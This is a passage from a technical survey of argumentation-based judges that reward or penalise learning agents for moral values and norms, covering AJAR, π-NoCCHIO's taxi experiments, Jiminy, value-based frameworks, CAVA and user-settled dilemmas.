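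Other experiments used larger graphs to compare more semantics. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, found that preferred and CF2 semantics predicted people's judgments better than grounded semantics. CF2 also did better than preferred semantics, but only one of the themes they used provided data for that comparison.

The same researchers then ran a study with 61 undergraduates and 12 graphs of three to eight arguments. *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) describes the task, in which islanders say where treasure is buried and which other islanders are not trustworthy. The students saw the arguments in words and as a graph, and marked each one as accepted, rejected or undecided. They answered alone, discussed the arguments in small groups, and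 then gave a final individual answer.

The table shows how often three of the semantics predicted the final answers correctly. The second column covers 27 students whose answers were mostly coherent and who coherently departed from grounded semantics at least once.

| Semantics | All 61 students | 27 "non-grounded" students |
|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| Grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |

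Among all the students, CF2 and grounded semantics did about equally well, and both did significantly better than preferred semantics. But grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who marked "undecided" whenever in doubt would match it closely without working through the graph. Cramer and Guillaume think that 22 students did this, and suggest that grounded semantics did better than in their earlier study because the task was harder. The researchers selected the group in the second column for departing from grounded semantics, so that column should be read with care.

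CF2 did worse than the competing semantics on one graph, which contained a loop of six arguments. *SCF2* (2019) proposes a related semantics that predicted the students' answers better than both CF2 and grounded semantics, though not significantly.

These results don't determine which semantics a moral judge should use. As Bezou Vrakatseli and her co-authors point out, people are often bad at reasoning about probabilities, and nobody thinks this refutes probability theory. But designers of moral judges have more reason than logicians to care about people's ordinary judgments, because they rely on people to say which actions respect a value. If most people would blame the driver in the example and the judge's verdict is different, the designer should at least know why.

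The experiments are only indirect evidence about this, since they mostly concern factual claims about cars, animals and buried treasure. Bezou Vrakatseli and her co-authors included one moral topic, animal testing, and its ratings were similar to the others. None of these studies asked people to judge whether an agent's action respected a value. Chaput's group plans a more relevant experiment for 2027, but it concerns whether people understand AJAR's verdicts, and they could understand a verdict and still disagree with it.

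## Judging whether a norm was broken

Judging whether an agent broke a norm, such as a ban on stopping in the road, requires a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score. In his 2026 thesis, Alcaraz adapts AJAR's judges to give such verdicts. He calls the design π-NoCCHIO, a play on Pinocchio. The π is the usual symbol for a learning agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and "No" stands for "normative".

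### Values and norms

AJAR combines the moral scores and the reward for the agent's main task into one number, so an agent can make up for a poor moral score by doing its task very well. Alcaraz thinks this is acceptable in ethics, where people often compromise between values, but not for norms. For example, a taxi may not speed just because the fare is large. He adds that an ethical agent has to recognise which situations are unethical, whereas an agent under norms follows the norms without re-evaluating them.

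The distinction is less sharp in practice because norms have exceptions, and many of these are compromises that somebody made earlier, such as letting taxis stop where other cars may not. The practical difference is who makes the compromise. Under π-NoCCHIO, people write the exceptions down in advance, and the agent can't add to them by earning more reward.

### The norm as an argument

Each norm has its own graph, in which the norm itself is an argument. The judge only needs to know whether that argument is in the grounded extension. Exceptions attack the norm, much as excuses attack a charge in the affordability graph.

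Unlike a charge such as "bought much energy", which is active only if the agent did what it describes, a norm is active whenever its condition holds, even if the agent obeyed it. For example, the norm F(stop | on_road) forbids stopping on the road, and it is active for every vehicle on the road, including the moving ones. The graph therefore shows only whether the norm applied, and a separate test is needed to check whether the agent complied. The agent violated the norm only if the norm is undefeated and the agent failed to comply with it.

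The arguments come from several *stakeholders*, such as a taxi company and the police. Nobody can consult them after every action, so a program stands in for each one. This stakeholder model contains the arguments that the stakeholder considers relevant, the attacks the stakeholder would make, and counts-as rules that produce arguments from facts. The judge first converts the state into simple facts, for instance that the vehicle is on the road. For each norm, it then takes four steps:

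1. Each stakeholder model produces the relevant arguments that its rules support in this situation. This does the work of AJAR's filter.
2. The judge merges the stakeholders' arguments into one set, and their attacks into another.
3. It computes an extension of the merged graph, normally the grounded one.
4. It returns −1 if the norm is in the extension and the agent did not comply. Otherwise it returns 0.

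### A taxi stops on the road

Alcaraz works through the case of a self-driving taxi that has stopped on a city road at 16:23, during its working hours. There is a car park within 40 metres that has at least ten free spaces. The graph for the norm against stopping contains one exception and three ways to cancel it:

- "Is a taxi" attacks the norm, because taxis need to let customers in and out. This argument comes from the taxi company.
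- "Not in service" attacks "is a taxi". This also comes from the company.
- "Parking spot near" and "high-speed road" each attack "is a taxi". Both come from the police.

In this situation, the live arguments are the norm, "is a taxi", and "parking spot near". Nothing attacks "parking spot near", so the judge accepts it and deletes "is a taxi", which it attacks. The norm then has no attacker, so the judge accepts it too. The taxi is stationary, so it did not comply, and the verdict is −1.

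The judge also considers the norm against speeding, which is live in every situation. The company's argument "no traffic" attacks this norm, but the police's argument "no exception in cities" defeats "no traffic", so the norm stands. A stationary taxi isn't speeding, so the verdict is 0. The judge adds up the verdicts for all the norms and sends the agent a total of −1.

The next table applies the graph for the stopping norm to other cases, all on ordinary city roads.

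| Situation | Accepted arguments | Complied? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private car stopped, no parking near | the norm | no | −1 |
| Taxi in service, stopped, no parking near | "is a taxi" | no | 0 |
| Taxi off duty, stopped, no parking near | "not in service", the norm | no | −1 |
| Taxi in service, driving, parking near | "parking spot near", the norm | yes | 0 |
| Taxi in service, driving, no parking near | "is a taxi" | yes | 0 |

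A verdict of 0 can mean that the agent obeyed the norm, that it had an exception, or that the norm's condition didn't hold. A learning agent doesn't need to know which, since it shouldn't receive a penalty in any of these cases. An accident investigator would need to know, and could find out by running the stakeholder models again on the recorded state.

### Merging the stakeholders' arguments

Merging the graphs lets one stakeholder answer another. In the merged graph, the police's point about the car park defeats the company's exception. If the company and the police each judged the stop separately and then voted, that point could not change the company's verdict.

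But merging also gives each stakeholder a lot of power. Suppose the company adds the argument "customer in a hurry", which attacks the speeding norm. Unless somebody has already added an attack on this argument, it defeats the norm. Alcaraz ranks the stakeholders, but a high rank wouldn't help the police, because the judge uses the ranking only when the norm remains undecided. He acknowledges that this way of exchanging arguments is naive and suggests replacing it with a proper debate between the stakeholder models. A simpler safeguard would be to limit who may create exceptions to each norm.

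The ranking matters when two arguments attack each other. Suppose the company thinks a sick passenger justifies speeding, and the police think nothing justifies it near a school. Each side rejects the other's argument, so "sick passenger" and "near a school" attack each other, and "sick passenger" also attacks the norm. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty.

To break the tie, the judge looks at which stakeholders consider each argument relevant. If one argument has a supporter who outranks everybody on the other side, the judge deletes the attack on that argument. If the police rank higher, "near a school" defeats "sick passenger", so the norm still applies and speeding violated it. If the company ranks higher, the exception applies and the verdict is 0.

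This rule can fail to break the tie. If the police rank highest but consider both arguments relevant, they are on both sides, so nobody outranks everyone on the opposite side. The rule also covers only mutual attacks, so it can't resolve a cycle of three arguments in which each attacks the next.

A fixed ranking is also a crude way to settle a moral disagreement, since the lower-ranked stakeholder may have the better reason. For devices in shared homes, *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) instead offers a procedure for comparing the reasons of the people involved, aiming for a decision that the device can justify to all of them.

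### When the norm remains undecided

If the ranking doesn't settle the matter, the judge treats the norm as defeated and returns 0. Doubt therefore favours the agent.

It seems unfair to hold an agent to a prohibition when the stakeholders' arguments don't settle whether it applies, which is one reason for this default. Criminal courts likewise acquit a defendant when reasonable doubt remains. The default also means that the judge reports a violation only when the norm survived all the objections. This matters because the agent puts avoiding violations ahead of its task, so if the judge also reported doubtful violations, the agent would give up any amount of useful work to avoid them.

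However, the comparison with a court is weak. Courts give defendants the benefit of the doubt because wrongful punishment harms them, whereas a −1 during training harms nobody. The people at risk are those the norm protects, in this example schoolchildren. The default also reverses the usual burden of proof for exceptions, since a driver who claims an exception to a speed limit normally has to prove that it applies. And where the ranking can't break the tie, a stakeholder can get an exception just by keeping the argument unresolved.

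A designer could reverse the default by treating the norm as binding unless an accepted argument attacks it. The two defaults give different verdicts only in deadlocks, so the designer could choose between them norm by norm. For example, the designer could resolve deadlocks in the agent's favour for a parking rule but against the agent for a speed limit near a school. This seems better than one default for all norms, because mistakes are much more serious for some norms than for others.

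### Advice before the action

Alcaraz took the idea of stakeholder models from Jiminy, an architecture that advises an agent before it acts. π-NoCCHIO instead judges the result afterwards.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) illustrates the original version with a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The system can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The family, the manufacturer and the law each supply norms, and the resulting arguments have two preferred extensions, one for alerting the police and one against. To choose between them, Liao and colleagues rank the values behind the arguments instead of the stakeholders, with legality first. The result still depends on how the system compares sets of values. One method selects the extension for alerting the police, but another rates both extensions equally.

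Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, describe a fuller version that checks for moral dilemmas at four levels:

1. It considers each stakeholder's norms separately.
2. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph.
3. It combines the norms themselves, so that a single argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
4. It uses rules of its own to decide which stakeholder takes priority in this context.

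The main example is a smart speaker whose recordings reveal a serious threat to society. The manufacturer supplies the rule that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. The law supplies the norm that anyone doing business there must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. Neither stakeholder can derive an obligation to comply from its own norms, but Jiminy can at the third level. In this example, the third level adds new conflicts without resolving the old ones. The fourth level resolves them by giving the law priority over the user if there is a threat, and the user priority otherwise. The speaker therefore reports the threat and complies with the GDPR.

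π-NoCCHIO merges arguments but not norms, so it works like Jiminy's second level. It would miss the GDPR argument unless one stakeholder's model contained both rules. Its ranking of stakeholders is also the same in every situation.

The two designs also handle doubt differently. Liao and colleagues use preferred extensions for the speaker because they find that the grounded extension "easily leads to empty recommendations". If there is no dilemma, Jiminy recommends every obligation that belongs to at least one extension. For the sick passenger, this rule would uphold the speed limit, because the norm and "near a school" form one of the two preferred extensions. Sceptical acceptance, which Alcaraz suggests for preferred extensions, would let the taxi speed. If a dilemma remains after the fourth level, Jiminy can leave the agent free to choose, which is closer to π-NoCCHIO's default.

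Unlike advice given beforehand, a judge's verdict comes too late to prevent an agent's first violation. An agent that learns from verdicts has to break norms to learn about them, so it needs a safe place to train, such as a simulator.

Alcaraz has three main objections to relying on Jiminy's advice. Jiminy doesn't learn from the consequences of actions, so it may forbid a small violation now that would have prevented a worse one later. It has to reason while the device is in use, which takes computing power. And the stakeholder models stay in the device, where other people could read or alter them. After training, π-NoCCHIO no longer needs its stakeholder models, so the company can remove them before it puts the taxi on the road.

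The supervisor in *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) can block forbidden actions, give the agent extra punishments for violations, or do both.

### Fewest violations first

π-NoCCHIO's agent keeps the judge's verdicts separate from its task reward, following the norm-guided agent in Neufeld's dissertation. For each action in each state, it learns two estimates. *Q*<sub>R</sub> is the total task reward it expects if it takes the action and then behaves as well as it can, and *Q*<sub>V</sub> is the total of the verdicts it expects. To choose an action, it first keeps only those with the highest *Q*<sub>V</sub>, which are the ones with the fewest expected violations. From these, it takes the one with the highest *Q*<sub>R</sub>. This is called *lexicographic selection*, because it resembles sorting words by their first letter and using the second letter only to break ties.

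In another of Alcaraz's examples, a customer is waiting beside a city road with a 50 km/h limit and a parking spot nearby.

| Action | *Q*<sub>R</sub> | *Q*<sub>V</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The agent rules out stopping and driving at 70, then chooses 50 over 30 because it reaches the parking spot sooner.

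A simpler design would subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. With a penalty of 30, stopping would still be worth 70, so the taxi would stop. A penalty above 40 would prevent this, but if rewards have no upper limit, a customer could bring in enough reward to make stopping worthwhile under any fixed penalty.

Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either. It would improve a negative reward, and a second violation would cost nothing.

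Penalties can work if the designer calculates them carefully. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) describes a method by Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan for finding penalties large enough that an agent with optimal behaviour breaks norms as little as possible and gives priority to the most important ones. In one test, an agent had to stay out of dangerous areas and, more importantly, reach a market by a deadline. It entered a dangerous area once, because otherwise it would have been stuck, but did not do so again, even though it could have collected more resources that way.

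The same researchers found a problem with rewarding compliance instead of punishing violations. For example, a norm might require a car to stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. When there are none, the car complies whatever it does, so it could collect reward by delaying the end of its trip. π-NoCCHIO avoids this because its judge gives 0 for compliance.

The basic version of π-NoCCHIO counts all violations equally, so the agent would choose one grave violation over two trivial ones. Alcaraz suggests either ranking the norms and learning a separate estimate for each, or giving each norm a weight. With weights, enough minor violations could outweigh a serious one, but the agent still couldn't trade any of them for task reward.

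The agent may also give too little weight to violations in the distant future. Learning agents usually *discount* later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. Alcaraz advises against discounting violations when the task has a fixed end, but he used a factor of 0.99 in his tests. At that rate, a violation 50 steps away counts as 0.61 of a violation now. Since the agent considers violations first, it would sacrifice any amount of reward to postpone a violation it couldn't avoid.

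### The taxi tests

Alcaraz tested the design in a simulated town, a 10 by 10 grid of road, pavement and walls. The taxi has to pick up a passenger and drive to a building, for which it earns 100 points. At each step, it moves in one of four directions and loses 1 point if it moves slowly or 0.5 if it moves fast. It loses 10 points if it hits a wall. One passenger is waiting on the road, and another is at a parking spot, where the taxi loses 5 points for a pick-up. The simulation restarts after 60 steps.

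Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, moving fast, and stopping on the road. The pavement norm has no exceptions. The speeding norm has an exception for a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening, which counts as running late. The stopping norm has the same exception, but this exception doesn't apply if there is parking nearby or if the taxi is off duty in the morning or at night.

He compared an agent that uses strict lexicographic selection with one that has a tolerance, δ. In the first stage, the tolerant agent also keeps any action whose *Q*<sub>V</sub> is within δ of the best. Suppose three actions have *Q*<sub>V</sub> values of 0, −0.2 and −1, and *Q*<sub>R</sub> values of 10, 15 and 20. The strict agent takes the first action. With δ = 0.3, the tolerant agent takes the second, accepting slightly more expected violations for a better reward.

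The agents trained for two million steps in tests A and B. Alcaraz then assessed the final behaviour in a separate run without random exploration.

| Test | What was different | Best possible reward without violations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | basic version | 79 | 77, no violations |
| Taxi-B | no time cost before the pick-up, and 50 points for it (45 at the parking spot) | 140.5 | 140.5, no violations |
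| Taxi-C | a simulated human could suspend the exception to the speeding norm, with a probability of 10% | not given | learned to comply with the change |
| Taxi-D | a new map with a short cut across the pavement | not given | strict agent kept to the road; tolerant agent took the short cut |

The agent in Taxi-A loses two points because it knows the time only in blocks of five steps. It can't tell exactly when the morning ends and it can legally pick up a passenger, so it takes a step back to be safe. In Taxi-B, the agent found that it could wait until evening, when the exception let it drive fast, an example of what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance.

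These results show that an agent can learn when an exception applies and when something cancels it. They don't show that π-NoCCHIO is better than other designs, because both agents are versions of it. Alcaraz did not include Neufeld's original agent, an agent trained with AJAR, or one with ordinary penalties. The tests also leave out the most disputable parts of the judge, which are how it ranks the stakeholders and how it treats an undecided norm, because none of the three norms' graphs contains a loop.

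In Taxi-D, the tolerant agent had δ = 1 and earned more reward than the strict one, but committed one violation. This brings back the trade between norms and reward that the design was meant to prevent. δ limits how much the agent can trade in each decision but not in total, because the agent applies the same tolerance at every step. On a map with several such short cuts, it could cross the pavement at each of them.

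## Judging by several moral values at once

π-NoCCHIO puts all the stakeholders' arguments about a norm into one graph. AJAR gives each moral value a graph of its own, and an argument in one graph can't attack an argument in another. The aggregation function then combines the judges' scores into one reward.

*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* gives a practical reason for keeping the graphs separate. A designer can add or remove a value without working out how its arguments affect those of the other values. Two graphs with 13 arguments each have 13 × 13 = 169 pairs of arguments across them, and an attack could run in either direction, so a designer who merged them would have to consider 338 possible attacks. With separate graphs, a community that changes its mind about a value only has to replace that value's judge.

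The separation is incomplete, though. In the published affordability graph, good comfort excuses large purchases, even though comfort is what the judge for security of supply is meant to assess. The designer has settled part of the conflict between these two values inside the affordability graph. The supply judge then gives credit for the same comfort, so a comfortable household that buys a lot of energy benefits twice.

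### Three ways to combine the scores

Let *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ be the scores from *m* judges. Chaput compares three aggregation functions:

- *average* = (*f*₁ + … + *f*ₘ) / *m*
- *minimum* = the lowest of the scores
- *weighted random* = one score drawn at random, where the probability of drawing judge *j*'s score is (1 − *f*ⱼ) divided by the sum of (1 − *f*ₖ) over all judges *k*

Suppose three judges give scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.6 and the minimum is 0.1. For the weighted random function, the distances from 1 are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.2, gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. Over many such steps, the reward would average about 0.28.

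Under the average, a good score on one value makes up for a bad score on another. An agent that scores 1 on three values and 0 on the fourth gets 0.75, more than an agent that scores 0.7 on all four. The minimum reverses this ranking, giving 0 to the first agent and 0.7 to the second. Chaput bases the minimum on the Aristotelian principle of choosing the action whose worst consequence is the least immoral. The agent always has a reason to work on its weakest value, and once that value improves, another becomes the weakest.

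However, the minimum relies on the scores being comparable. It treats 0.4 for sustainability as worse than 0.5 for affordability, although both numbers depend on how many arguments the designer happened to write. It also gives too much influence to irrelevant values. Under the simple scoring function, a building scores 0.5 for inclusiveness even if none of that value's arguments apply to it. If it scores 1 on the other three values, its average is 0.875 but its minimum is 0.5.

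### A value that gets stuck

Chaput noticed that the minimum can stop an agent from learning if one graph is badly written. Suppose a graph has only one pro argument, and four con arguments that are always live and that nothing attacks. Under the simple function, the best possible score is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The next table shows the reward as the agent improves on three other values while this one stays at 0.2. For the weighted random function, it shows the average reward.

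| Score on each of the other three values | Average | Minimum | Weighted random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

When the reward is the minimum across the values, nothing the agent does for the other values raises it. The reward still drops if one of them falls below 0.2, so the agent learns only to avoid terrible behaviour.

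Chaput introduced the weighted random function to solve this problem. The agent would usually receive its lowest score, but would sometimes receive another and could learn from it. In the table, the average reward rises until the other three scores reach about 0.73, then falls. A score close to 1 has little chance of being drawn, so improving it mainly makes the agent more likely to receive the score stuck at 0.2. Once the other three scores reach 1, the agent receives 0.2 every time.

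An agent that learns to maximise its reward would therefore do better by staying mediocre on the values it could master. This can happen even when the graphs are well written. With scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, raising the 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the average reward from 0.28 to 0.25. Using the average of the scores as the reward avoids this problem, because raising any score raises the average.

The weighted random formula also fails in two cases. If every score is 1, all the distances are zero and the probabilities are 0/0, so a program needs a special rule for perfect behaviour. Scores above 1, which the ratio scoring function can return, can produce impossible probabilities. For example, if one judge gives 3 and two give 1/3, the formula yields 3, −1 and −1.

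Chaput suggests looking for better functions in social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of several people. One candidate is *leximin*, which compares the lowest scores first and, if they are equal, the next lowest. With leximin, an improvement on the other values would count even when one value is stuck. But leximin only ranks sets of scores, while the learning algorithm requires a number. Another suggestion is a "meta-judge" that takes into account all the verdicts and the agent's history. For instance, it could ignore one neglected value for a while so that the agent can learn the others.

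### Ranking the values inside one graph

An older approach, by the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, puts all the arguments in one graph and lets people disagree about how important the values are. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, define a *value-based argumentation framework* as a tuple ⟨*Ar*, *att*, *V*, *val*, *P*⟩:

- *Ar* is a finite set of arguments, and *att* is the set of attacks between them.
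- *V* is a non-empty set of values.
- *val* assigns to each argument the one value that it promotes or defends.
- *P* is a set of *audiences*, each of which is a ranking of the values.

An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above the value of the attacker. For example, buying a new car would prevent a holiday. Jeremy loves cars, so for him the argument for the car defeats the argument for the holiday. Sarah prefers the holiday and can manage with her old car, so for her the attack fails. To find out what an audience accepts, a program deletes the attacks that fail for that audience and computes the extension of the remaining graph.

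The energy grid provides a slightly larger case. A household bought electricity from the national grid on a cold evening, and three arguments might apply:

- *Warmth*: buying was right, because the home would otherwise have been cold. This promotes security of supply.
- *Pollution*: buying was wrong, because the national grid's sources are more polluting. This promotes sustainability.
- *Full battery*: the household had stored enough energy to heat the home.

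*Warmth* and *pollution* attack each other, and *full battery* attacks *warmth*. Since *full battery* is a factual claim, its value is truth, which every audience has to rank first. Otherwise an audience could reject a fact because it dislikes the consequences.

| | Audience 1: supply above sustainability | Audience 2: sustainability above supply |
|---|---|---|
| Battery empty | *warmth* | *pollution* |
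| Battery full | *full battery*, *pollution* | *full battery*, *pollution* |

The two audiences agree when the battery is full but reach opposite verdicts when it is empty, and each could then explain its verdict by how it ranks the values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, and *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does.

Without a ranking, *warmth* and *pollution* would defeat each other, and the grounded extension would contain no arguments when the battery is empty. A ranking removes most such deadlocks. Any loop that involves more than one value must contain an attack from an argument with the loop's lowest-ranked value on an argument with a higher-ranked one. That attack fails, which breaks the loop. So if no loop stays within a single value, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is also the grounded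 extension.

If the only arrow in Sarah's graph runs from the car to the holiday, the attack fails and both arguments survive, although she can't choose both options. The designer also has to draw an arrow from the holiday to the car, so that the holiday defeats the car for her.

Computing the verdict for one audience is fast, but comparing audiences can be slow. Four values have 24 possible rankings and ten have more than 3.6 million. Deciding whether any ranking would make a given argument acceptable is NP-complete. *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, by Morgan and Wyner, examined 57 articles and found that complexity was the most frequently mentioned limitation. The field also lacks realistic test cases for comparing methods.

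### Deciding and judging

Chaput argues that value-based frameworks suit making decisions, because the designer has to consider how the values interact, whereas separate graphs suit judging. The history of value-based frameworks gives some reason to doubt this claim. Bench-Capon took the idea of an audience from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who came from legal theory and used the courtroom as an example. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that when precedents don't settle a case, judges have to ask which outcome would better serve the purposes of the law, and they may rank those purposes differently. Almost a fifth of the cases that the US Supreme Court hears end in a five-to-four decision.

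Unlike a court, however, AJAR's judges don't have to find for one side. When the battery is empty, audience 1 accepts *warmth* and discards *pollution*, so the objection doesn't appear in its verdict. Separate judges could score the purchase 1 for security of supply and 0 for sustainability, which would preserve both considerations. Chaput is right if judging means grading an action against each value. If it means reaching one overall verdict, a ranking of the values seems better, because people can see and dispute it.

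AJAR's agents receive one overall number, so its designers have to decide how to prioritize the values. Averaging gives the two values equal weight in every situation, so scores of 1 and 0 average to 0.5 whether people care more about warm homes or clean energy.

### Priorities that depend on the context

People may reasonably rank values differently in different circumstances. *CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that accounts for this, called Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment. It starts from *features*, which are things an agent can observe or measure. Features influence values, those values can influence more abstract ones, and every chain ends at a single *root value*. The designer specifies which states of a feature each value favours and which of two competing values has priority.

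A *context* is a set of conditions and a set of changes to this model. When all the conditions are true, the program adds some parts to the model and removes others. If two active contexts conflict, the more specific one takes precedence. A context is more specific than another if its conditions include all of the other's and at least one more.

The program then builds arguments, each consisting of an option, a feature the option affects, and the chain of values from that feature to the root. Arguments whose chains meet can attack each other, depending on the priorities where they meet. An argument is acceptable if it attacks every argument that attacks it.

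McKinlay and colleagues illustrate the method with a garden sprinkler. One value, functioning, favours a watered garden. The other, conservation, favours using no water. By default, functioning has priority. There are four arguments:

- *A*₁: turn the sprinkler on, judged by whether the garden is watered.
- *A*₂: leave it off, judged by whether the garden is watered.
- *A*₃: turn it on, judged by water use.
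- *A*₄: leave it off, judged by water use.

In dry weather, *A*₁ attacks *A*₂ because a watered garden is better than a dry one, and *A*₄ attacks *A*₃ because using no water is better than using some. *A*₁ also attacks *A*₄ because functioning has priority. Only *A*₁ is acceptable, so the sprinkler should be on.

Rain activates a context in which functioning no longer has priority and the garden gets watered even with the sprinkler off. *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₄ are then all acceptable, so turning the sprinkler on is defensible. But leaving it off satisfies both values, so the system should leave it off.

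CAVA doesn't use the grounded extension, and its test of acceptability has no reinstatement, so an argument must counter its attackers itself and can't be defended by another argument. This changes the result in dry weather. If the three attacks above are the only ones, *A*₁ defeats *A*₄, the only attacker of *A*₃, so the grounded extension would include *A*₃ as well. That would be odd, since *A*₃ supports the sprinkler on the ground that it uses water. But without reinstatement, cancelling an excuse restores the charge only if the charge itself attacks the excuse, so CAVA's method couldn't handle cancelled excuses as AJAR does.

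McKinlay and colleagues apply the method only to the sprinkler. They ran no experiment and leave a software version for future work, so nobody yet knows how well people could write such models for a harder problem. On the energy grid, AJAR uses circumstances to decide which arguments are active, but combines the scores by the same rule in every situation. Contexts like CAVA's could change that rule, for example by giving security of supply more weight in a cold winter.

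### A robot with seven duties

Instead of using a fixed ranking, a system can also learn from examples when one consideration outweighs another. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that assists an elderly person and has six possible actions and seven duties, such as minimising harm and respecting autonomy. In each situation, a decision tree built from an ethicist's examples scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for strong satisfaction.

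In one situation, the robot's battery is full, and the patient has refused to take a medication after the robot's reminder. The table shows four of the actions and the four duties on which at least one of them has a nonzero score. "Warn" means telling the patient that the robot will notify an overseer if the refusal continues.

| Action | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
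| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

To compare two actions, the robot uses a principle that a program learned from pairs of actions on which ethicists agreed. The principle has ten clauses, and each sets a minimum for the difference between the two actions on every duty. Warning beats charging under a clause that requires the preferred action to score at least one point higher on minimising harm and limits how much worse it may score on other duties. Warning scores two points higher on minimising harm and stays within the limits.

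Liao and colleagues turn these comparisons into an argument graph. Each action in the table has an argument in its favour. The other two actions, reminding and engaging the patient, satisfy no duty in this situation, so they get no argument. Each comparison adds an argument against the losing action. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, and warning beats each of the other three actions in the table, so the robot warns the patient. The graph also shows why the robot doesn't charge instead. Warning is better at minimising harm, and this outweighs both the patient's loss of autonomy and the benefit of a ready robot. The explanation leaves out doing good because the two actions are equally bad in that respect.

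The learned principle is more flexible than a ranking of the duties. If the first action is one point better at minimising harm and the second is two points better at preventing prolonged immobility, with everything else equal, the principle favours the second. If the second action's advantage on immobility is only one point, different clauses favour each action. The two actions then attack each other, and the principle gives no reason to choose one over the other. If these are the only two actions, the grounded extension is empty.

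Liao and colleagues prove that the arguments select exactly the actions that the principle already ranked first, so the graph justifies the robot's choice but never changes it. In AJAR, by contrast, the arguments determine the verdict. The robot's method also needs ethicists to agree on enough examples, and they are least likely to agree in the conflicts where people most want guidance.

### What a single number hides

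Any aggregation function gives the same reward to some very different actions. The thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* calls these cases *collisions*. For example, averaging gives 0.5 both to an action that scores 0.5 on each of two moral values and to one that scores 1 and 0. Taking the minimum gives 0.2 both for scores of 0.2 and 0.2 and for scores of 0.2 and 0.8.

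Suppose an agent can take three actions, whose expected scores on two values are (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the agent only knows the averages, all three score 0.5 and it may as well choose at random. But the choice is a dilemma, and somebody has to decide whether to satisfy both values moderately or to sacrifice one. Somebody looking at the agent's rewards would see only mediocre conduct and might conclude that it needs more training, which wouldn't help if no better action exists.

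In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin give three reasons against combining ethical scores into one. Doing so leaves the moral choice to engineers, makes the agent's behaviour harder to explain, and can't accommodate preferences that change. Giving each value a weight wouldn't solve the problem either. Chaput notes in *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives* that using weights means assuming that a certain amount of one value is always worth a certain amount of another.

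### Letting users settle the conflict

In Chaput's alternative, the agent receives every judge's score and learns a separate estimate for each value. A user decides what to do when the values conflict.

The agent first has to recognise a dilemma. An early version discarded an action if another was at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The situation counted as a dilemma if more than one action remained, which happened every time. For example, with four values, an action estimated at 0.9 on all of them doesn't rule out one estimated at 0.900001 on the first and 0 on the rest.

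In the final version, the user sets a threshold for each value. For each value, the agent divides its estimate for an action by the estimate it would have if the action had always earned the maximum score, because an estimate of 6 is good if the maximum is 7 but poor if it is 11. An action is acceptable if its ratios reach the user's thresholds on every value, and a situation is a dilemma if no action is acceptable. If the estimates in the three-action example are already ratios, the situation is a dilemma with thresholds of 0.6 but not with thresholds of 0.5, which the first action meets.

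When a dilemma arises, the user chooses an action and defines the dilemma's context by setting a lower and upper limit for each of the eleven quantities the agent observes. The agent repeats that choice whenever another dilemma falls within the limits. Chaput had tried to group similar dilemmas automatically, but one method still produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, far too many to ask a person about.

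Chaput and colleagues tested this on the energy grid with AJAR's judges. The user had to intervene 42 times in 10,000 steps, mostly near the beginning. The program cut the average number of options per dilemma from 45 to four by removing inferior and nearly identical actions. But the only user was one of the researchers, who knew the system well. Other people might find it hard to set 22 limits for a context, or might later regret making the context too broad.

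A separate run showed another benefit of keeping the scores apart. The researchers generated 20 random sets of weights and let an agent act on each. All 20 agents scored about 0.2 on environmental sustainability, although each did almost perfectly on at least one other value. An overall average would have hidden this weakness. The separate scores don't show its cause, which could be the judge's graph, the learning algorithm or the grid itself.

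Giving users control also lets them ignore a value. A user who sets the threshold for sustainability to zero will never face a dilemma because of it, however much the household pollutes. Chaput asks whether users should have this freedom but doesn't settle the question. The freedom seems reasonable for a value that mainly affects the user, such as affordability. But neglecting inclusiveness or sustainability does much of its harm to other people, so there is a good case for a minimum threshold that the user can't lower.

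## Where the arguments come from and what a graph leaves out

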